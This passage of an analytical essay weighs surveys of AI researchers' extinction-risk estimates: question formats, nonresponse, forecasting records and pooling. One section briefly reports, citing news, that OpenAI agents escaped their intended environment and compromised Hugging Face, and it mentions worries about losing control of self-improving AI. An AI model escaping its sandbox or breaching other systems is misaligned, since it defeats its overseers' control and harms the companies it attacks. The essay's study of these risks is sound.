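All these questions asked for percentages, so comparing them can't reveal an error caused by the percentage format itself. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and skilled generalist forecasters debated threats to humanity. The team's longer 2023 report includes a separate survey of 912 college graduates. Asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI.

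In a follow-up with the same sample, the researchers first showed people ten examples of probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then gave their estimates by filling in X in the phrase "1-in-X chance". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The estimate for AI had previously been 2 percent, or 1 in 50, so it fell by a factor of 600,000.

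The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which caused the drop. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suggested both explanations. One pointed out that people mostly see "1 in X" used for lotteries and percentages used for elections, so each format may suggest a different size of number. Another thought that a list with so many tiny probabilities would pull answers down in any format. That commenter proposed giving one group the tiny examples as percentages and another group more ordinary examples, such as rolling a five with a die, as odds.

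People also have trouble with very small numbers. Cohen, Ferrell and Johnson's *What Very Small Numbers Mean* reports five experiments in which people converted proportions below 1 percent between relative frequencies, decimals and displays of dots, and made several kinds of systematic error. Someone who vaguely thinks extinction is "very unlikely" may have no particular number in mind, and may choose one that the questionnaire offers.

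This doesn't make the lower figures more accurate. If humanity faced a 1-in-15-million risk of extinction between 2022 and 2100, and the same risk in every later period of that length, it could expect to survive for more than a billion years. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years. In Rodriguez and Harris's (2024) interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger himself says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's estimates could be too high or too low.

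### Grace's replies

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys of AI researchers, responds to the criticism. She argues that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001 percent, and who feels obliged to type a whole number, would naturally type 0 or 1, not 5. This seems right, and it refutes the idea that researchers wrote 5 percent to mean "one in a million", but they may still have made smaller errors, such as typing 5 for 2. The argument also doesn't fully address the experiment, which suggests that people may have no stable estimate to round.

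Grace also argues that if people who answered 5 percent really meant less than 1 percent, it is hard to say what those who answered 10 or 50 percent meant. It would also be strange if many researchers genuinely believed the risk was above 10 percent but few believed it was around 5. This is a good argument against revising down only the answers of 5 percent, but it is weaker if the percentage format inflates all the answers, as it may have done for the graduates.

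A third reply is that people who have thought more about AI's effects give somewhat higher estimates. If comparisons with other unlikely events lowered estimates, theirs should be lower, because they should already have come across plenty of such events. But their estimates may be higher only because worried people think about AI more, and thinking about AI isn't the same as comparing its risks with lightning strikes.

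Finally, Grace makes three fair points: the effect in the Karger experiment is extreme, she knows of only one such result, and nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable. Grace and colleagues add that AI researchers' quantitative training might make them less susceptible to the effect. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, also expects a smaller effect among the tournament's experts, most of whom had already formed views. But a critic in the same discussion observed that the effect was six orders of magnitude, so a much smaller one could still be large. If the change of format lowered the AI researchers' answers by only three orders of magnitude, their 5 percent would become 1 in 20,000. The experiment gives good reason to test the format on AI researchers, but it doesn't show what they would answer.

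### What researchers say worries them most

A University College London (UCL) survey seems at first to contradict the 5 percent median more directly. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent prioritized existential risks.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports that the team sorted 3,718 of the answers by hand. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). Existential risk was at 3.4 percent. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0) separately, although these largely overlap with AI Impacts' extinction questions. Together, the three categories account for at most 8.4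 percent of the answers, because some answers fell into more than one category.

The two findings are compatible because the UCL survey asked people to name their greatest worry, while AI Impacts asked for a probability. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of destroying humanity can still name fake election videos as the greatest worry, because they think AI is almost certain to flood elections with them. AI Impacts' respondents held similar priorities. When the 2023 survey asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86 percent chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other scenario.

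Open-ended questions also produce low figures for any particular answer, because people have to think of it themselves. Rethink Priorities (2024) makes this point about a survey in which the Existential Risk Observatory asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. About 7 percent of Americans and 11 percent of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. Few people thought of AI unprompted even when asked about extinction, and the UCL question didn't mention extinction.

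Still, the UCL result should make us a little less sure that the 5 percent is a considered belief. We might expect someone who had thought carefully about a 1-in-20 chance of extinction to rank it above misinformation, but very few researchers do. They may worry most about what they see every day, or they may give the 5 percent when a questionnaire asks for it and not otherwise think about it. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that probability surveys hide the uncertainty and diversity of scientific opinion. This is true of the headline median, but much less true of the full set of answers, which ran from 0 to 100 percent.

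Different questions can also create an apparent change in opinion. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 35 percent said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have shifted in three years, but the two percentages don't show by how much, because favouring a slowdown is different from feeling most optimistic about one.

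### Who did not reply

About 15 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 answered, which is normal for such a survey. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 percent, but the rate was typically about 10 percent when more than 20,000 people were invited. The UCL survey, which recruited in a similar way, had a response rate of 4 percent.

Who chooses to take part can greatly affect a survey's results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median risk estimate of 70 percent after a Harvard event on AI risk, among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after it. These people had chosen to attend a discussion of a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they don't represent Harvard, let alone AI researchers. Their question also assumed "unimpeded" AI development.

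The main worry about the sample of researchers is that sceptics stayed away. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected particularly to questions that required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, because almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. He would prefer research that carefully assesses each risk, and he doubts that most respondents make such assessments.

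Dietterich's objection to the assumption applies to the outcome question but not to the extinction questions, which don't include it and had higher average answers. His refusal is harder to dismiss, because if many people with his views left when he did, the published answers are too high. Van Erven shared some of his complaints but took part, so the data include at least some critics.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually respond to strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspects that the survey attracted junior people and people keen to be heard, and she criticises the team for leaving out conferences on AI ethics. Grace and colleagues found some support for her guess about seniority when they looked up 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations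 responded at 69 percent of the overall rate, women at 66 percent and people working in industry at 61 percent. In the journal version of their paper, Grace and colleagues say that most groups responded at similar rates, which seems to understate these differences a little.

These differences probably had little effect on the results. Respondents in academia and industry had the same median. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes in either direction, but they are only about a tenth of the field. People in Asia also responded at 84 percent of the overall rate. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so including more of them would probably have raised the average.

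### How far the checks go

The 2023 invitation, like the first survey's, was deliberately vague and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". But it listed the organisers' affiliations and linked to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have worked out more. In 2022 Grace tried several combinations of logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for its concern about AI risk. All of them got similar response rates, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment.

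Few people left the survey once they had started answering, and on average 96 percent of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Dietterich doesn't count as a drop-out because he read the questions without answering any. AI Impacts estimates that about 15 percent of people who looked at the questions also answered none. They could see only the first three pages, and extinction didn't come up until the third, so many had probably left before they reached it.

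If everyone who looked at the survey and left had answered and given the worst outcome less than 5 percent, the share giving it at least 5 percent would have fallen from 58 to about 49 percent, and the median would have dropped just below 5 percent. But nearly all of them would have had to answer that low, and only 42 percent of the people who stayed did, so including them probably wouldn't have lowered the median.

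The result also probably doesn't depend on an excess of enthusiasts among the respondents. In 2023 only 10.3 percent said they had given the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines "a great deal" of thought. If all of them gave the worst outcome at least 5 percent and we removed them, about 53 percent of the remaining respondents would still have given it at least 5 percent. Grace ran a similar check by keeping only people who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little". Their median on the extinction questions was 5 percent, the same as for everyone, and people who have thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote a view on it.

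However, removing the most engaged respondents can't detect missing sceptics like Dietterich, who had thought about the subject and refused. It also can't rule out that, among people who had thought little about it, the more anxious ones were more willing to answer questions about the future. Grace acknowledges that some researchers avoid the survey because of their opinions. In 2024 she gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't taken part, and twelve did. Two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from research like this, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from other problems. From this very small sample, she guesses that about 10 percent of non-respondents might have such motives, though she thinks this unlikely.

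Even 10 percent of non-respondents, about 1,570 people, would have a limited effect. If all of them would have answered below 5 percent and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, 53 percent of the whole field would still answer 5 percent or more. The assumption about the other non-respondents is the weak point, because there are about 14,000 of them and little is known about their views. If only 48 percent of all non-respondents would give the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 58 percent of respondents, the true median for the field would be below 5 percent. Comparing the two groups' citation counts and employers can't rule out a ten-point difference in opinion.

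The mean is more sensitive to who responds. If non-respondents were on average half as worried as respondents, the mean for the general extinction question would be about 9 percent across the whole field instead of 16. There is little evidence either way. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether a higher response rate changes the answers, which would be a far better check than any of those above.

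Critics also point to the survey's funding. According to Scientific American, AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on threats to humanity's survival. Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. Funding could distort the results only through the questions or the choice of participants, and anyone can inspect the questions. Half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction.

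### What to do when the wording moves the answer

The simplest response is to average over the wordings. Most respondents gave two relevant answers, with means of 9 and 16.6 percent, which average to about 13. This is reasonable for someone who can't tell which wording is best, just as the mean was reasonable for someone who couldn't tell which researcher was best. A reader who had adopted 16 percent comes down by only three points, and a reader who prefers medians stays at 5 percent, since three of the four wordings produced that median.

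Averaging can't remove an error that all the wordings share, and the Karger experiment suggests that asking for percentages may be one. But that possibility doesn't require a tiny credence. If a reader thinks the graduates' 2 percent and their 1 in 30 million are equally likely to be right, the reader's credence should be about 1 percent, half the higher figure. Geometric pooling would give about 1 in 38,000, but that result depends on the exact size of the smaller number, which is the part of the experiment we have least reason to trust.

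The same reasoning applies to the researchers' estimates. A reader who starts at 13 percent, and thinks it equally likely as not that the percentage format created nearly all of that figure, should lower the estimate to between 6 and 7 percent. If the reader also assumes that non-respondents are half as worried as respondents, the estimate falls to a little under 4 percent. These assumptions are fairly pessimistic about the survey, so a modest reasoner can sensibly take from it a range of 4 to 13 percent, which includes the median. One striking result from college graduates isn't enough reason to ignore the survey.

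A fairly simple experiment could narrow the range. If AI Impacts gave a random tenth of its next respondents the "1 in X" version of the extinction question, it would have nearly 300 answers to compare with the percentage estimates, enough to detect a tenfold drop.

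## How far to trust the researchers' foresight, and how to update a 2023 answer

Nobody can check the researchers' estimates of extinction risk yet. But they also predicted when AI would reach dozens of milestones, and some of those dates have passed. If they were very bad at forecasting their own field, a modest reasoner would have less reason to defer to them about its dangers.

### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

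Levermore (2023) compared the 2016 respondents' median forecasts for narrow tasks, such as playing the video game StarCraft, with what AI systems had publicly done by early 2023. The comparison used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the milestone arrived and 0 if it didn't). The respondents' forecasts scored 0.21, where 0 is perfect and 0.25 is the score for giving every milestone a 50 percent chance.

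This is only slightly better than saying 50 percent every time, but the researchers weren't consistently too early or too late. By Levermore's count, they expected nine milestones to have happened, and ten had. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything sooner by the same factor.

The researchers seem to have been better at predicting the overall pace than which tasks would come first. If ten of the survey's 32 narrow tasks happen, someone who gives each task a 31 percent chance also scores 0.21, though nobody in 2016 knew that the right number was ten.

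The result is also fragile, because deciding whether an AI system has "done" a task takes some judgment. Reassessing two milestones raised Levermore's score for the researchers from 0.19 to 0.21, which cut their lead over someone who always says 50 percent by a third.

The 2022 forecasts look worse. Respondents predicted that several milestones were about five years away, but ChatGPT arguably reached them within months. They also gave future dates for some milestones that AI systems had probably already reached. The team had kept every task from the 2016 questionnaire, even those it thought AI could already do, so respondents had to notice for themselves when a task had already been achieved.

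### Two dates for the same event

In 2016 the researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance of HLMI by 2061. By 2022 that date had moved one year earlier, to 2060. By 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had moved another thirteen years earlier, to 2047.

The shift toward earlier dates between the 2022 and 2023 surveys seems real. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the chance of HLMI by certain years, and others for the years by which the chance would reach certain levels. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 17 years. Even the 34-year estimate was shorter than the 37 years from both groups combined in 2022.

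But forecasts for individual tasks hardly changed. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, 21 had forecasts that moved earlier and 11 had forecasts that moved later, and the average shift was one year. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its forecast date could move a lot if respondents changed their minds about the last few. The HLMI forecast moved thirteen years, though, and such a large difference may also mean that many respondents were reporting a general impression that AI was speeding up.

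The date depends even more on the wording. The team asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and their forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, since jobs consist of tasks, yet the two dates are about 70 years apart. The gap was more than 60 years in all three surveys.

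Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Also, before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away.

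The jobs they named were most often in computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers. Less than three years later, Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers and reported in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that researchers at the top AI companies worried more about automating their own job than any other.

The respondents also seem not to have known how much they disagreed. When the team asked 671 of them how far they differed from the typical AI researcher on the date of HLMI, only 10 percent said "a lot", although the forecasts varied enormously. This suggests that most people gave their own impression without adjusting it towards their colleagues' views. That would make the answers more useful to pool, because there would be less double counting.

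### The Riemann hypothesis

Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, the researchers expected AI to take longest to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. They gave this an even chance of happening by 2050. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

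One could object that a human helped with the proof. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude moved far ahead near the end. But the survey counted a task as feasible once a leading lab could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to try, so the milestone may have arrived before the proof did. Either way, it came more than twenty years before the date by which the researchers gave it even odds.

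An even chance within 27 years doesn't mean no chance within three. If we assume for simplicity that the chance was the same every year, the probability of success within three years was

1 − 0.5^(3/27) = 7 percent.

Someone who makes 39 well-calibrated forecasts, each giving an event a 7 percent chance, should expect two or three of the events to occur. A critic who searches the list for a task that AI mastered very early will probably find one even if the forecasts were excellent.

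However, the researchers had put this task last, so nobody had to search the list for it. They expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals, and the same proof presumably meets that standard too. They also expected a robot to be able to wire a new house ten years before AI solved a famous mathematical problem, and that order now looks wrong.

To estimate roughly how much this one result should count, we can compare the hypothesis that the forecast was sound with the hypothesis that researchers expect mathematical milestones to take three times too long, so that the true even-odds date was nine years away. The chance of success within three years was 7 percent on the first hypothesis and 21 percent on the second, so the proof favours the second by nearly 3 to 1. A reader who began by thinking the two equally likely should now be about 74 percent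 confident that the mathematical forecasts were too slow. This is substantial evidence from a single event, but much weaker than "the experts were out by 24 years" suggests.

A series of surprises in the same direction would be a better sign of poor calibration. Stephanie Chan, one of the 1,171 employees of leading AI companies who signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), writes in it that the speed of progress has surprised her every few months in recent years, however often she updates her predictions. A well-calibrated forecaster should be surprised about equally often in both directions. Anyone who can predict that the next advance will also come earlier than they forecast should move their forecast now.

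### Why bad dates need not mean bad risk estimates

A researcher can be badly wrong about when HLMI will arrive and still be right about what will happen when it does. Only one of the survey's questions about catastrophe has a time limit, and even there timing matters little. If a researcher thinks HLMI would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and goes from 80 to 95 percent sure that it will arrive within the century, their answer rises only from 8 to 9.5 percent.

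The date matters more if an early arrival makes the catastrophe more likely, for example by leaving less time to work out how to control such systems. A researcher who expected decades of preparation and gets a few years should probably raise the 10 percent estimate too. How much to raise it depends on whether safety research mostly needs time or mostly needs advanced systems to study, which can't be determined from the survey's dates.

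The milestone forecasts also tested a different skill from forecasting extinction. They concerned familiar technical tasks, and researchers could watch AI improve at many of them. A forecast about extinction also has to account for how companies and governments will behave, and nobody has had any practice at making one. Levermore likewise cautions that accuracy on the nearer milestones may not be much evidence of accuracy on the later ones. So a good score in 2016 is only slight evidence for the 5 percent, and the miss on the Riemann hypothesis is only slight evidence against it. The miss also doesn't show that 5 percent is too high, because people who underestimated AI's ability in mathematics may well have underestimated its other abilities, including dangerous ones.

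### Discounting by trust

A reader who only partly trusts the researchers needs two numbers besides their estimate. One is a prior, meaning the credence the reader would have without the survey, and the other is the weight to put on the survey. Suppose the prior is 0.1 percent and the reader puts half the weight on it and half on the survey's median of 5 percent. Linear pooling gives

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.55 percent.

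Geometric pooling uses the odds, which are 1 to 19 for the survey and 1 to 999 for the prior. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives odds of about 1 to 138, or 0.7 percent. The table shows the results for other weights and for a reader whose prior is one in a million.

| Weight on the survey | Linear, prior 0.1% | Geometric, prior 0.1% | Linear, prior 1 in a million | Geometric, prior 1 in a million |
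|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 0.15% | 0.5% | 1 in 340,000 |
| 25% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 1 in 66,000 |
| 50% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 1 in 4,400 |
| 75% | 3.8% | 1.9% | 3.8% | 1 in 290 |

Under linear pooling, making the prior a thousand times smaller has almost no effect. The prior can't be negative, so the result can't fall below the survey's weight times 5 percent. Someone who wants a result below half a percent has to give the survey less than a tenth of the weight, however low their prior. Geometric pooling has no such floor, so a low enough prior can bring the result as close to zero as you like.

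Whether to use the linear or the geometric result depends on what the weight means. If "half the weight" means a 50 percent chance that the researchers' answer is a good guide and a 50 percent chance that it is worthless, the laws of probability require the linear result. Most people who distrust the survey seem to have this meaning in mind. The geometric result suits a reader whose prior rests on solid evidence that the researchers haven't considered.

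The researchers' forecasting record can show whether they are systematically too early or too late, but not how much weight to give their estimates. Their Brier score of 0.21 is 16 percent better than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent, but that doesn't justify a weight of 16 percent, because how much forecasters know is different from how far to believe them. Someone who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads also scores 0.25, even though you could trust their forecasts completely.

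Readers should also avoid applying the same discount twice. The lower end of the 4 to 13 percent range already allows for the percentage format and for missing sceptics. Someone who then halves that range because they doubt the researchers' foresight gets about 2 to 6.5 percent, and should have a reason for the second discount that wasn't already a reason for the first.

### Whether a modest reasoner can have a prior

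The calculation gives the reader's own opinion as much weight as those of thousands of researchers combined, which is hard to reconcile with modesty. If the reader counted as one more respondent to the 2023 outcome question, their prior would have a weight of 1 in 2,705.

The usual reason for a low prior is that new technologies haven't wiped people out before. AI researchers know this too, and it is presumably part of why most of them gave low answers, so a reader who lowers the survey estimates because of it counts it twice. A reader could justify a separate prior with evidence the researchers lack, but few readers have any such evidence about human extinction.

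But even a strictly modest reasoner has to be able to doubt the experts. Deciding whom to defer to requires a view of who is reliable, and someone who can't form one has no more reason to consult AI researchers than astrologers. So the reader can legitimately say there's a 50 percent chance that the researchers have no idea. It is less clear that the reader can then use their own estimate for that case, since a modest reasoner would first turn to the next best-placed group.

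That group's estimates may not be reassuring. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competition between AI developers, cites two much higher estimates alongside the researchers' medians of 5 to 10 percent. In 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, gives a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if developers go through the most dangerous period at full speed. The second figure ought to be higher than an overall estimate because it assumes particularly bad conditions. Even without it, a reader who weights the survey's 5 percent and Samotsvety's 25 percent equally gets 15 percent, nearly six times the figure that the prior of 0.1 percent produced.

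One could also find more sceptical forecasters, but a modest reasoner shouldn't choose which group to fall back on by its answer. Relying on one's own prior makes that kind of selection easier, because there is nobody else to check it against. A prior of 0.1 percent is defensible if some well-placed group holds it, but then the reader is deferring to that group.

### Looking for a newer survey

All of this discounting starts from answers that people gave in October 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 with the same questions and announced in its 2025 FAQ that the results were "coming soon". When a forum user asked for recent data in AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Katja Grace replied on July 30, 2025, that the results should be out soon. As of early December 2026, they don't seem to have appeared. They would help show whether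 the 5 percent estimate held for another year, but they would also predate most of the events that make readers want an update.

The survey that Sandle reported in November 2026 is much more recent, and it found a majority in favour of slowing or stopping the most advanced AI. Before updating on it, a reader would need to know who the respondents were and exactly what they were asked. Even then, the result would be about policy, and someone could favour a slowdown because of a 1 percent risk of extinction or because of unemployment. It is weak evidence that researchers have become more worried, but it doesn't provide a probability to replace the old one.

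In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the AI safety community gave a median probability of 25 percent, and a mean of 34 percent, for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their lowest answer was 5 percent, the same as the machine-learning researchers' median. But people who choose to spend their careers on a danger tend to think it serious, and one critic complained that the organisers had selected participants partly for sharing a set of ideas. So we can't tell from these answers how opinion among AI researchers in general has changed since 2023.

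The language models that Julian Kauk asked the 2023 question in November 2026 can't do so either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* explains that the models had no web access, so they couldn't look up anything that had happened since their training. They also weren't very consistent. When Kauk asked the same model the same question several times, differences between its own answers made up nearly half of the variation in single answers.

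People still use the 2023 figures because they have nothing better. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* appeared in November 2026, three years after the survey closed, and it cites them as what AI researchers think.

### What has happened since 2023

Elga's rule for someone who knows more than the expert requires the reader to ask what the 2023 respondents would say if they knew what has happened since.

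Several developments would probably raise their estimates. AI has become much more capable, and in ways that could speed up its own development. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) writes that the idea of AI systems designing better AI systems, which then design better ones still, was abstract and futuristic until recently. He thinks current systems' skills in programming, mathematics and research now make it plausible, that companies are starting to pursue it, and that we lack clear frameworks for thinking about how it would turn out. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also see a real risk that AI's capabilities will grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it.

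There have also been failures of control. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised the AI company Hugging Face, and that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development in response. In 2023 a researcher could reasonably have thought such an escape was science fiction.

Individual experts have also sounded alarmed. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophically and irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026) reports an estimate made after a colleague resigned over similar concerns. These statements should move a reader less than the headlines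 suggest, because journalists rarely write about researchers who remain calm, and estimates of 10 percent or more were already common among the 2023 respondents. However, the Anthropic researcher's estimate was for everyone dying, which is worse than the outcome in the extinction questions.

Other developments should lower the estimate. The simplest is that three years have passed without a catastrophe. If a researcher had put the total risk at 5 percent and thought a tenth of it fell in those years, the remaining risk would now be about 4.5 percent. A researcher who expected the danger to begin only with HLMI shouldn't lower their estimate because of those years.

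OpenAI paused some of its work in response to the escape, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked the US government to support tools for slowing development. This is also mildly encouraging, and might reassure a 2023 respondent who assumed that developers would ignore the danger until too late. But Axios also reports that the Trump administration, which has largely resisted binding regulation of AI, sees slowing down as a threat too, and the employees are asking for tools that don't exist yet.

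A reader can use Bayes' theorem to update the survey's 5 percent estimate on any of this news. If the escape of OpenAI's agents is twice as likely in a world where AI eventually causes a catastrophe as in one where it doesn't, 5 percent becomes 9.5 percent. If such accidents are equally likely in both worlds, because any immature technology has them, the estimate stays at 5 percent. Choosing between these ratios requires a view of how AI could get out of control and whether small failures lead to large ones, and the reader deferred to the researchers for lack of such a view. A reader who makes the adjustment alone is again relying on their own judgment of AI, with the survey as a starting point.

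A more modest goal is to predict how the researchers themselves would react to news about capabilities. The one precedent suggests that their estimates of extinction risk would change only slightly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released and the researchers moved their date for HLMI thirteen years earlier, but these estimates barely changed.

This could mean that the researchers think the risk has little to do with the date, or that many of them give the same vague answer each time. The events of 2026 might affect researchers more than a better chatbot did, because those events include actual losses of control. The median could also double from 5 to 10 percent with only a small shift in the answers near the middle. A modest reasoner could reasonably guess that the same survey would find a median of 5 or 10 percent today. Justifying a guess much further in either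 direction would take more knowledge of AI than most readers have.

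## Whether a five percent median obliges serious concern

A reader who has settled on a credence of about 5 percent still has to decide what to do about the risk. People who say that such a figure calls for serious concern may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own argument: that somebody should investigate the risk, that governments should spend a lot of money reducing it, or that companies should develop AI more slowly.

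The case for investigation is the simplest:

1. People who are well placed to judge give AI a real chance of causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and nobody has shown that they are wrong.
2. When a possible loss is that large, even a small chance of it is worth investigating if the investigation costs little by comparison.
3. Therefore the risk deserves investigation.

The case for substantial spending has to show that the money would help:

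1. AI has some chance of causing such a catastrophe.
2. Spending money now would make that chance smaller.
3. The expected benefit is larger than the cost, and larger than the benefit of spending the same money on something else.
4. Therefore the risk deserves substantial resources.

The case for a slowdown needs the most support:

1. Developing AI more slowly would make a catastrophe less likely, for example by giving researchers more time to learn how to control it.
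2. Governments or companies could bring about a slowdown without handing the lead to less careful developers.
3. The reduction in risk would be worth more than the benefits people would lose by waiting.
4. Therefore AI development should slow.

The extinction questions directly address only whether a catastrophe might happen. AI Impacts didn't ask how much a given amount of money or delay would reduce its probability.

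### Investigating the risk

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This rule supports investigation. Emergency rooms follow it when they examine many people who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because missing a real one is much worse than a false alarm. Price concludes that anyone who wants to set aside the risk from AI bears the burden of proof, as the prosecution does in a criminal trial.

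In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace makes the more limited claim that confident assurances of safety can't rest on expert agreement, because the surveys show that many researchers are worried. She thinks this is enough to justify serious investigation. Her argument would be almost as strong if the median were 1 percent, and it doesn't require anyone to forecast accurately.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers reaches a similar conclusion without deferring to anyone's estimate. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he explains why he joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which the Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Gowers is less worried than Tsimerman and doesn't consider himself an expert. He joined because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be, and with stakes this high he wants as many people as possible to think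 seriously about the question.

Some of the survey's critics agree with Grace that the risk should be investigated. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in the survey, told Scientific American that careful risk assessment needs funding.

### The expected-value argument

The usual argument for spending money on an uncertain danger compares the cost with the average benefit. If Δp is the reduction in the probability of the catastrophe, L is the loss it would cause and C is the cost of the measure, then the measure is worth taking when

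Δp × L > C.

Gowers gives an example. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, then with about 8.2 billion people alive the expected number of lives saved would be

0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million.

Gowers's figure of over eight million expected lives saved assumes that the work lowers extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 5 to 4.9 percent. The work would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everybody and would otherwise make no difference. Gowers just writes "0.1%", which could also mean a thousandth of the existing risk, and removing a thousandth of a 5 percent risk would save only about 410,000 expected lives.

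The formula uses the reduction in risk, so lowering the risk from 16 to 15.9 percent is worth as much as lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. The size of the risk matters because it limits how large the reduction can be. To save those 8.2 million expected lives, the mathematicians would have to remove one fiftieth of a 5 percent risk, but all of a 0.1 percent risk. Gowers supposes the reduction of 0.1 percentage points, and nobody has measured what a mathematics institute could achieve.

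In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies this kind of reasoning to whole countries. He starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value preventing one death. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average annual output per person of about $85,000. He also points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

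In Jones's model, a country spends part of its income for ten years to reduce a single risk of extinction at the end of that period. His baseline assumes that spending can remove at most half the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He gives future generations no weight. The best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year if the risk is 1 percent, and 8.3 percent if the risk is 0.5 percent.

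Jones cites the 2023 survey, but his baseline risk of 1 percent covers only about a decade. A 5 percent risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.5 percent per decade, and at that level the optimal spending on reducing the risk in his model would be 8.3 percent of GDP. Optimal spending falls to zero when the risk is below about 0.24 percent per decade, or 2.4 percent per century, so the model supports no spending if the risk over the century is 1 percent.

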